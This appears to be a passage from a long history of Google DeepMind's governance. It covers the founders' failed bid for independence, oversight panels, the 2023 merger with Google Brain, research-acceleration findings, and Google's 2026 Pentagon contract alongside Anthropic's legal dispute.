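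In this version, control would have passed from Google to DeepMind's new board and whoever supplied the money. This would not necessarily have improved safety. The founders' complaint about Google was that a profit-seeking company should not control AGI, but investors who put in $5 billion normally expect a return too. Leaving Google would not have settled how to restrain the new owners.

The attempt failed because Alphabet owned DeepMind and did not want to sell. The founders' main leverage was the possibility that the researchers would leave with them, which was a real threat since the researchers were most of what Google had bought. But the threat was hard to use, because those who left would have had to give up the code, the computers and the name, and the founders and early staff would have lost what remained of their earn-outs.

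DeepMind meanwhile acted as if it were already partly independent. In March 2016 its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Hassabis had promised a $1 million prize for the match without Google's approval, and Alphabet's finance staff had to hurry to find the money. At a retreat in Scotland in 2017, Hassabis and other leaders told staff that they planned to break away. People who knew of the effort said it also affected the research, because Hassabis looked for achievements that would strengthen DeepMind's position and told staff to choose problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize. Google has denied that a Nobel was ever an aim in itself.

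### The "global interest company" and the term sheet

The most original proposal was to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". No country's law provided for one, so the founders would have had to build it from existing legal forms. They wanted something close to a public benefit corporation, whose directors would serve a purpose wider than shareholders' returns. The plans reported in 2021 included a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. In Britain, many non-profits are companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders, so nobody can gain control by buying shares.

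A structure like that goes further towards the founders' stated aim than a nine-seat board, because it removes the owner who could overrule the directors. It would also have required Google to give up more, since Alphabet would have gone from owning DeepMind to being its funder and customer, with only the rights it could secure by contract. Without shareholders, someone else would have had to choose the directors and be able to dismiss them if they neglected the company's purpose. If the founders had chosen them, DeepMind would have been independent but had little oversight.

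Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, proposed instead to split DeepMind. Google would have kept direct control of the work that mattered to its products, and any new structure would have governed only the rest. But DeepMind developed general methods and applied them to many problems, so the same ideas and often the same people served both kinds of work. Almost any general system developed in the independent part would have been useful to Google's products, and the two sides would have had to argue about ownership each time.

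The LessWrong reviewer, drawing on Mallaby, describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017 and thinks Pichai sounded short-sighted about what AI could become. The reviewer believes Google's founders understood this better, but by then they took little part in running the company. The people who had made the 2014 promises were therefore no longer deciding whether to extend them.

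In 2018 the two sides drew up a term sheet under which DeepMind would receive $15 billion over ten years, but it never became a final agreement. A term sheet sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract, and it usually does not oblige anyone to complete the deal.

The $15 billion over ten years looked generous then, since $1.5 billion a year was about four times DeepMind's loss in 2017. At the rate Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026, however, it would last less than five months. An independent DeepMind would have had to return to Google or find other investors long before the ten years were up. The funder could have demanded more control in each new negotiation, and DeepMind's board could not have kept refusing without another source of money.

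### What each side wanted

Google had solid business reasons for its reluctance. Search, advertising, translation and other products increasingly depended on AI, and DeepMind's researchers were among the best in the field. DeepMind's British accounts show more than $7.8 billion in revenue over the five years to 2024, all from other parts of Alphabet. If DeepMind had been a separate company, Google would have had to bargain for that technology, and competitors might have bought it too. Google had also covered DeepMind's losses. Shareholders could reasonably ask why Alphabet should pay for the research and then give up control over how it was used.

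Google also objected that outside directors have interests of their own, and the board's meeting at SpaceX had strengthened this argument by providing a vivid example. A director who is independent of the company may still have investments, political commitments or ambitions that conflict with the role. But companies routinely manage this problem by requiring directors to declare their interests, excluding them from certain decisions and barring them from working for competitors. Google's objection was a better reason to choose and restrict outside directors carefully than to have none.

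DeepMind's leaders argued that no single company should control technology as powerful as AGI. Several people who knew of the effort have said Hassabis believed that only a DeepMind detached from Google's profit motive could develop AGI responsibly. Some of them said he also thought he was the scientist best placed to do it safely. Mallaby, who admires Hassabis, told Axios that the usual criticism of him is that he is so consumed with winning that it distorts DeepMind's mission.

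One episode supports that criticism. Around 2019, according to four people familiar with it, OpenAI's leaders offered Hassabis a deal. If either laboratory came close to AGI, it would tell the other, and the two would work together so that neither cut corners on safety to win. Hassabis preferred to go on alone, and he may have had sound reasons to distrust OpenAI, given how it began. But the deal would have placed an outside restraint on DeepMind without requiring Google to give up ownership, and he turned it down while asking Google to accept outside restraint on itself.

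### Two experiments with outside reviewers

DeepMind did create one oversight body that worked in public, though only for its health projects. Its Independent Review Panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. The members included Richard Horton, the editor of the medical journal The Lancet; the National Health Service's former head of kidney care; and the chair of Tech City UK, a body that promoted technology companies. Suleyman, who led DeepMind's applied work, promised that members would be unpaid, have no contracts and be free to speak publicly.

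Such a panel can embarrass a company but has no power to stop it, and this one was set up after the decision that caused the most trouble. In 2015 the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed to give DeepMind about 1.6 million patients' records for an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. In 2017 the British data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law. Silicon UK's *DeepMind Co-Founder Suleyman Departs For Investment Firm* lists the data controversies among the troubles of Suleyman's time at DeepMind.

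In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google, and the panel came to an end. The panel's remit covered DeepMind's health work, so the move left its reviewers with nothing to review, and Google did not have to override or persuade them. Any oversight body that a company attaches to one of its departments has this weakness, unless the body keeps its authority when the technology moves.

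In March 2019, Google itself set up a broader body, an external council to advise on the ethics of its AI. The council had no power to block projects. Google dissolved it about a week later, after opponents objected to two members: Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company.

Accounts differ on who brought down the council. Mallaby emphasises critics on social media, whereas Mind Matters (2019) attributes the controversy to Google's own employees and counts it among several successful campaigns by staff, who had also challenged the company's part in defence programmes. Both groups took part, but the employees' role is more interesting. They had no formal authority over Google's AI, yet they made the company reverse a decision within days because it needed their work and goodwill. That was more influence than the council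 would have had, but it was unreliable as oversight because it depended on enough people being angry about the same issue at once.

The council's quick end gave Google an argument against outside boards in general, on the grounds that people would fight even harder over the members of a board with real authority than over those of an advisory one. But Google had announced its choices without first agreeing with its staff on how to make them, and a council chosen through a process the critics accepted might have survived.

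### The end of the talks

Google called off the negotiations in late April 2021. Parmy Olson revealed this in the Wall Street Journal a month later, reporting that DeepMind's managers had sought more autonomy for years. Singh (2021) wrote in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, a summary of Olson's report, that the options had included a partial spin-out and the non-profit structure, and that an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would now review DeepMind's work. According to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a copy of another account of the Journal's story, the board was Google's Advanced Technology Review Council.

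The result almost reversed the 2014 agreement, in which DeepMind's founders had obtained a board with outside members to oversee what Google did with their technology. By 2021, Google's executives were overseeing DeepMind's work. This had some value as a safety measure, because senior executives can stop a project at once and have strong reasons to avoid a scandal. But it could not protect against the danger the founders had worried about, a decision by Google's leadership itself.

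Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for the original board, had already left DeepMind for a job at Google. In 2022 he joined Greylock, the investment firm where Hoffman was a partner. In Greylock's *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, Hoffman praised his concern for the ethics and governance of new AI systems.

### How far the accounts agree

Four main pieces of reporting cover this history, drawing on different sources at different times. When Hodson published in 2019, the talks were still secret, and his sources described the 2014 agreement as a serious constraint on Google. Futurism's *Internal Safeguards* naturally concluded from his article that if Hassabis ever achieved AGI, it might stay with him and his team. By 2021 that looked mistaken. Hodson's sources may have described the document accurately but misjudged its force, because an unpublished agreement that takes effect only when AGI arrives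 does little to stop an owner from tightening its control in the meantime.

Olson's report for the Journal came within weeks of the decision and is the best evidence of how and when the talks ended. A news agency's investigation from November 2025, which drew on sources including more than 30 current and former DeepMind employees and investors, better explains how they began. It is the source for Porat's opposition and the announcement in Scotland. According to the investigation, the push for autonomy was "overtaken by events", above all Hassabis's promotion after the release of ChatGPT. This is consistent with Olson's report, since Google ended the negotiations in 2021 and the promotion two years later gave Hassabis a reason not to reopen them.

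Mallaby gives most of the financial detail, including the pledges and the term sheet. As with the 2014 sale, he is a better source for what the founders wanted than for why Google refused. He describes three years of work by lawyers and bankers, which fit within the longer period in the other accounts, starting with Alphabet's creation in 2015. All of these reporters relied heavily on people with a side in the dispute, and Google has never published its own version. Its spokesperson said in 2025 only that DeepMind had looked for the best structure to achieve its goals, and that this "naturally" evolved.

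### Hassabis's verdict on governance

Hassabis has since concluded that safety depends on taking part in decisions rather than on governance structures. He can point to a safety board that helped to create a competitor, an advisory council that collapsed in a week, and years of negotiation over spin-outs that took up time he could have spent on research. Staying inside Google also gave him money and influence. In March 2026 Axios suggested that Google's ownership, which he had been unable to escape, might now be his biggest advantage, because for the time being he did not have to worry about funding.

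These experiences reveal little about boards with real power, however, because DeepMind never had one. The safety board's authority was secret and depended on a technology that did not exist. The review panel and the advisory council could only give opinions. The proposals that would have had legal force, from the nine-seat board to the global interest company, never took effect. Google's long resistance is weak evidence that they would have constrained it. A company has less reason to spend years refusing a structure that would change nothing, though it might also refuse to avoid the expense and complication.

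A proper test of the verdict would require a body with the power to stop a particular action, directors whom the parent company could not remove at will, someone with the right to go to court if the company ignored them, and money that did not depend on the company's approval. Even then the body could fail, because directors can be timid, badly informed or wrong. Hassabis may be right that good people matter more than good rules, but rules affect who takes part in decisions and whether they can stay after they disagree with the owner.

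Suleyman appears less ready to give up on the idea. *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, a 2023 80,000 Hours interview about his book *The Coming Wave*, covered the efforts to involve more people in these decisions. The programme's makers described those efforts as having failed "so far".

Relying on one insider has difficulties even while that person holds a senior post. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a former employee, describes sending Hassabis a proposal in 2026 about military uses of Google's AI. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, where it went no further, and Google signed a contract with the Pentagon without the restrictions the employee wanted. This is one side's account, and Hassabis may have prevented other things that outsiders never heard about. Part of the problem with this kind of influence is that outsiders cannot tell whether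 it is working or has stopped.

DeepMind's autonomy depends partly on who leads it. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet (Axios, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, 2026). His successor as head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai, who announced the change in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Several engineers told Fortune they feared that the barrier between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down without Hassabis (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). Google disputes this, saying that London remains central and that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. If Google withdrew that autonomy, the engineers could protest or resign, but they have no independent board to appeal to.

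## How Google reorganised its AI research after ChatGPT

When Google ended the talks over DeepMind's independence in April 2021, the laboratory stayed in London with its own chief executive and research agenda. A second laboratory, Google Brain, did similar work in California. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within five months Google announced that it was merging DeepMind and Google Brain.

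### Two laboratories and an unreleased chatbot

Jeff Dean, the engineer who had inspected DeepMind's code before Google bought the company, co-founded Google Brain in 2011. According to NDTV's *Google Names Nobel Laurate Demis Hassabis To New AI Role*, Brain researched AI separately from Hassabis's team. Its researchers sat close to the people who built Search and Translate, and much of their work went into those products, while DeepMind preferred to work on games and scientific problems.

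Both laboratories published freely. In 2017 a group made up mostly of Google researchers described the transformer, a neural network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, instead of reading them one after another as earlier designs did. Developers could therefore spread training over thousands of chips, which made it much easier to improve models by spending more money. OpenAI built ChatGPT on this design. Albergotti (2025) points out in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments* that Google was encouraging its researchers to share their discoveries when the transformer was published.

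Keeping two laboratories had a price, and the language models of 2022 give some idea of it. The computation needed to train such a model is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and $D$ is the number of tokens of text it reads. In March 2022 DeepMind's researchers reported that, for a fixed $C$, the best results came from about 20 tokens per parameter. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, beat their own earlier model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and had taken about as much computation.

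A week later Google's researchers in California presented PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, or only 1.4 per parameter. Setting $D = 20N$ in the formula shows that the same computation could have trained a model of about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, then, PaLM was nearly four times too big for the computation used to train it. It was still a strong model, and the California team had probably settled its design before the London results were ready. But if the two groups had been a single team, they would have had to learn this expensive lesson only once.

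In 2021 Google showed LaMDA, a model built for open-ended conversation, but did not let the public use it. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, wanted Google to release its chatbot technology. He left in 2021 with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, to found the chatbot company Character.AI. In 2022 Google dismissed Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had publicly argued that LaMDA was sentient. DeepMind also did not release its own chatbot, Sparrow, which it had trained to follow rules and cite evidence.

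Dean told staff in December 2022 that Google was waiting to release its chatbot because it had more reputation to lose than a start-up if the chatbot made things up. This was a real concern, since people relied on Google for facts. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a search page has room for many more advertisements than a chatbot's one-paragraph answer.

### The "code red" and the merger

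Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared an internal "code red" and moved teams from other work to AI products. In February 2023 the company announced its own chatbot, Bard. One of Bard's answers in the launch advertising wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

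Chatbots were still unreliable in early 2023, as Bard's wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope showed, but millions of people now liked the one OpenAI had released. Google's earlier caution may have been sincere, but it lasted only until the company faced competition.

In April 2023 Pichai announced the merger of Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive and Dean as chief scientist. Dean has said he had argued for something similar in a one-page memo, because Google was dividing its chips, people and ideas among several competing language models. The merged laboratory was to build one family of models, Gemini, and released the first in December 2023.

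The Gemini researchers worked in small teams on shared code. One team might work on the training text and another on how the model handles long documents. Each team tested its changes on small models first, and changes that helped went into the common recipe for the next large model. A full-size training run occupies an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, so a laboratory can do only a few and has to combine everybody's improvements in each. The drawback is that a disappointing run hurts everyone, whereas under the old arrangement one laboratory's failure would have left the other's model intact.

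Pichai then brought the laboratory closer to the product teams. In June 2025 he made Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer and the second-named researcher on the 2013 Atari paper, Google's chief AI architect as well, with the job of getting Gemini into products faster. Kavukcuoglu moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. He reported to Pichai in the new role and to Hassabis, who still ran the laboratory, as chief technology officer.

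### Tighter rules on publishing

In February 2023 Dean told Google's researchers that the company would hold back papers until it had turned the work into products. Two years later the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher told the newspaper that they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

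Google had an understandable grievance, because it had funded the transformer's development and OpenAI had made the most famous product out of it. Google's publication rules also affect safety in two opposite ways. If a method makes models more capable, keeping it secret may slow down less careful competitors, but it also prevents outside researchers from finding the method's faults. Google sorts papers by commercial value, which is a poor guide to which effect will be larger.

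### What DeepMind's accounts show

Because DeepMind is a British company, it has to file annual accounts, which Brain never did. After Google bought it, DeepMind had little income and borrowed from Google to cover its losses, which grew from £282 million in 2017 to £470 million in 2018 and £477 million in 2019. In 2019 Google also wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. DeepMind had already spent the money, so the write-off in effect turned the loan into a gift.

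In 2020 DeepMind reported its first profit, £44 million. Its revenue tripled that year, from £266 million to £826 million, while its costs rose by less than a tenth. The extra revenue came from Alphabet, still its only customer, paying much more for research. By 2024 revenue was £1.33 billion and operating income, the amount left after running costs, was £217 million.

This profit is little indication of whether the research makes money, because DeepMind could have reported the same figure even if its researchers had achieved nothing in 2024. Companies in the same group commonly charge each other cost plus a margin, largely to satisfy the tax authorities. DeepMind's costs that year were about £1.11 billion, so the £217 million is a margin of about 20 per cent on those costs.

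The accounts also understate what the programme costs, for several reasons:

- They cover the British company. The former Brain researchers in California mostly work for Google's American companies, so their salaries appear elsewhere.
- Google owns most of the chips and data centres. DeepMind's accounts include only as much of their cost as Google chooses to charge.
- They leave out income that Google gives up. Its cloud business could rent out the chips that researchers use, and Pichai said in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* that it was "forgoing short-term revenues" so that frontier research had enough compute.

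Analysts estimated that Google spent about $400 million training Gemini 3.5 Pro, which it abandoned without releasing, according to CzechCrunch's *Google po odmlce vrací úder, jeho nová AI má rozdrtit i ChatGPT*, citing Bloomberg. That is nearly a quarter of DeepMind's 2024 revenue.

Alphabet's capital spending, by contrast, overstates the cost of Google's AGI programme because it also pays for equipment that serves Search, YouTube and cloud customers. It rose from about $52 billion in 2024 to $91 billion in 2025, and in July the company raised its 2026 forecast from $190 billion to around $205 billion, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. The programme's cost lies somewhere between about $2 billion and $205 billion a year, and Alphabet does not publish the figures that would narrow that range.

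Investors have not always welcomed Alphabet's AI spending. Its shares fell 7 per cent in July 2026, when it announced higher AI spending without giving a release date for its delayed model, according to Reporter.gr's *Η Google αναδιοργανώνει την ηγεσία της στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. In the autumn the company lost half a trillion dollars in market value in one day, which Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* attributes to fear of the $205 billion spending plan. AI shares were falling generally at the time, so the plan was probably only part of the reason.

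### August 2026

In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, and many in the industry thought the company had caught up with OpenAI. It soon fell behind again. Pichai promised the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June 2026, but Google did not release it that month.

Several of the best-known researchers were leaving at the same time. David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, left in February to start Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In June Shazeer, whom Google had brought back in 2024 through an expensive licensing deal with Character.AI, went to OpenAI. The same week, John Jumper went to Anthropic. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

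On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis would move from chief executive to chair and that Dean was leaving after 27 years. Dean and three other Google veterans, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, were founding Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to automate research, starting with machine learning itself. Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer had led Gemini together, so Google lost all three in about two months. Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its computers, much as it does for Anthropic. Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company the team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

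Kavukcuoglu took over as a senior vice president, so nobody inherited the chief executive title that Hassabis had held since DeepMind's founding. Hassabis became chair, but he does not lead a board with power over Google, and a Google spokesperson said he would have few direct reports. He will advise on models and research and still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

Hassabis presented the move as his own choice. According to Daily Sabah, he wrote to staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture". Pichai wrote in his memo, which The Free Press Journal printed in full, that the two men had long been discussing the role and that Google had to "accelerate all this work". Neither explained why the change came on the same day as Dean's departure and while the flagship model was late.

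According to Hindustan Times' *Inside Google's AI reset*, which relays Reuters reporting, senior leaders in Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu because they expected Gemini's development to follow product needs more directly. Some former colleagues thought Hassabis had put science ahead of revenue, though his allies inside Google reject this. The delays may have hastened the change, but Kavukcuoglu had been reporting to Pichai for 14 months by then, so it continued a shift already under way.

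The reshuffle also concentrated Google's AI leadership in California. The person who now runs the laboratory works at headquarters there, and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads important work on coding models, also moved there from Britain. Hassabis and many researchers remain in London, so Google has technically kept to the 2014 condition that DeepMind stay there.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and confirmed that it had permanently dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro. Qubit's *Új, csúcskategóriás AI-modellt jelentett be a Google* (2026) reported that, by Google's own account, Argon beat rivals' models on several industry tests but lost on two of four programming tests. Some employees doubted that it was as good at real coding as its scores suggested. The research firm SemiAnalysis had written Gemini off in August, but by the end of November Google had released three more Gemini 4 models,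 Xataka's writer had switched to Gemini for coding, and observers again counted Google among the leaders.

Much of the work behind the improvement appears to predate the new management. Hassabis had already praised Gemini 4 in his farewell note, and Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times in November that much of the improvement came from bets the laboratory had made six or seven months earlier, in about April or May, when Hassabis was still in charge.

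### Is AI speeding up Google's own research?

Developers hope, and many safety researchers fear, that AI will take over the work of building better AI. They call this recursive self-improvement, because each model would help make a successor that is better at building AI. If one company achieved this first, its lead might grow quickly, and people would have less time between models to notice problems.

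In October 2026 Google DeepMind published its first overall assessment of how much AI was speeding up its own research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved, and the company judged the risk from AI speeding up its research to be low so far.

The Russian news report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind surveyed 12 senior leaders and specialists and examined its own records. AI wrote more than 75 per cent of the laboratory's production code, but in September staff handed over only 11.9 per cent of code changes entirely to an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself), up from 7.5 per cent in April. People still had to steer or contribute to the rest.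 They also chose the research directions, designed the experiments and worked out why training runs failed.

It may seem odd that AI can write three-quarters of the code without speeding up the whole. The explanation is that code is only part of the work. If coding takes up a fraction $p$ of a project's time and AI makes it $k$ times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/k}$$

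Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of the time and AI makes it twice as fast. Then the overall speed-up, $S$, is 1/(0.6 + 0.2), or 1.25. Even if coding took no time at all, $S$ would be only about 1.67, because thinking and waiting for experiments would take as long as before. Google saw a similar but smaller effect in 2025, when its AlphaEvolve agent made one important calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which shortened the training as a whole by about 1 per cent.

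Google DeepMind also tracked its progress on an index built from 92 tests. After 1 April 2026 the index rose by 0.118 points a month, 30 per cent faster than the earlier rate of 0.091, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the index had only about half a year of data after April and could hardly have detected a moderate speed-up. A gain of 25 per cent, as in the example above, is about the size of the difference that Google DeepMind saw and could not confirm. The finding does make a very large acceleration unlikely, which is the case people worry about most.

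Others at Google described the situation differently. In the same week, Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said the company was getting onto the track of recursive self-improvement. Pichai said in October that it was "pretty far from the end state", though AI already helped researchers with many parts of the work. In November, Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that advances in self-improvement had contributed to the faster releases and better models, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

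Kavukcuoglu said that in parts of the research, models now form hypotheses, train small test models and evaluate the results. Agents directly control a share of the compute set aside for Gemini, and Google expects that share to grow, according to GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026). People still approve the result, and Kavukcuoglu said Google would not give up human oversight.

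Most of this is compatible with the October finding. Agents can run many experiments while people still decide what the experiments are for, and several weeks had passed between the two statements. But the statements differ in emphasis and were made to different audiences. Kavukcuoglu was speaking when Alphabet had to justify $205 billion of spending, and models that improve themselves would help justify it. A safety report creates the opposite incentive, because a finding of rapid acceleration would oblige the company to act. I would give the October figures more weight, since they can be compared with next year's. Kavukcuoglu did not explain in detail how Google applies the technique or how much of the improvement it accounts for.

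### What would have changed without ChatGPT

Competition determined when Google released a chatbot. The company had the technology for more than a year before ChatGPT's release, and it released a product within four months afterwards.

The new publishing rules also look like a response to competition. Size alone had not made Google secretive, since it was already one of the richest companies in the world when it published the transformer. Rising costs would probably have had some effect eventually, because it is harder to give away an idea that took hundreds of millions of dollars to test. But Dean's instruction came less than three months after ChatGPT's release, and costs had not changed much in that time.

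ChatGPT's role in the merger is harder to judge. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), by May 2026 only five companies had been able to spend the billions of dollars that a leading model now costs. At that price even Google could hardly have kept paying for two rival programmes, and PaLM and Chinchilla had already shown the waste in running both. Still, Google had tolerated the duplication for nine years and could have afforded a few more. I suspect that cost would have forced a merger by the mid-2020s and that ChatGPT brought it forward.

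The race had less to do with Google's control over DeepMind than with the rest of the reorganisation. In 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, Pichai refused to let the laboratory go, and his reasons (the cost, and the value of the research to Google's products) only grew stronger. Competition did make the laboratory's day-to-day independence a bigger problem for Google, which now lost customers whenever a model was late.

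Demand from cloud customers would have pushed up Google's spending in any case. Its cloud business grew by 82 per cent in one recent quarter and needs data centres to serve that demand. But Google has kept some of its chips for research when it could have earned more by renting them out, which suggests that it is willing to give up cloud sales to stay at the frontier.

Competition does not always make a company release sooner. Google held back Gemini 3.5 Pro for months and then cancelled it, mainly to concentrate on a stronger successor, so the delay was not good evidence of caution. Google's record on safety reporting is mixed. In 2025 Fortune reported criticism of the thin safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the report for Argon ran to 217 pages. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the report's length but was frustrated that he often could not tell what the scores meant.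 He also noted that the leading laboratories increasingly rely on overall judgement instead of fixed tests, which works only if the people judging take safety seriously. At Google, the people making these judgements now work under a manager whom Pichai has told to "move fast and with clear purpose".

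## The ban on military use and the Pentagon contract of 2026

Unlike the private 2014 promise to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands, Google's later promises about military use were public, so outsiders can see when the company changed them and what its rivals and customers were doing at the time.

### The promises of 2018 and their removal

Google made its first public promise under pressure from its own staff. In 2018 it was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help choose targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*.

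Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build or supply AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people or directly help injure them, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That year DeepMind, its founders and Jeff Dean signed a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

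According to Hassabis, the 2014 condition had excluded armies and intelligence services altogether. The 2018 principles covered the whole of Google but excluded only certain uses, so the company could still sell the Pentagon email or data storage.

The 2023 merger with Google Brain made the older promise much harder to keep, because DeepMind now developed Gemini, which Google sells through its cloud business. Read literally, the 2014 condition would have kept Google from selling its main AI product to any military. Google's cloud customers include governments with armies, such as Israel, which has had a $1.2 billion contract with Google and Amazon, called Project Nimbus, since 2021. In May 2024 about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5 per cent of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. Google kept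 the Nimbus contract and that year fired more than two dozen employees who had protested against it.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika explained the change in a post. They cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together.

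Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner thinks this cannot be true, because Hassabis had just removed two prohibitions from them. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms. But outsiders can check a contract against a list of forbidden uses, while only Google knows how it weighed the benefits and harms.

### Anthropic's refusal

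In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's terms already allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

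Anthropic later sued, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the negotiations. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or tamper with military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

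Amodei refused, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that fire without human control and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do. He accepted that the government makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

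OpenAI, which had publicly supported Anthropic's two restrictions, announced its own deal for classified work the same day. After protests from staff and customers, Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and promised to renegotiate parts of it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for classified networks. Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms.

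### Anthropic in court

The government had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company sued in two courts. The law at issue in California concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. On 27 August the judge there ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had not given the company a chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's model.

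The law at issue in Washington is broader, because it applies to "any person" who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September the appeals court there ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, and according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority counted this as manipulation whatever the company's motive. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now label any contractor that enforces restrictions officials dislike, even lawful ones.

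As a result, the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and it was still pending two days later. Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

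Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported Anthropic's request. They argued that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if every safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority's reasoning makes this worry more serious because it concerns restrictions trained into a model, and training is one of the main ways developers make models safe.

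### What Google signed

Google signed its contract on 27 April 2026, nineteen days after the Washington court had refused to suspend the ban on Anthropic. A spokesperson called it an extension of an agreement from November. Neither side has published the text, but a source told The Information that it lets the Pentagon use Google's models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose".

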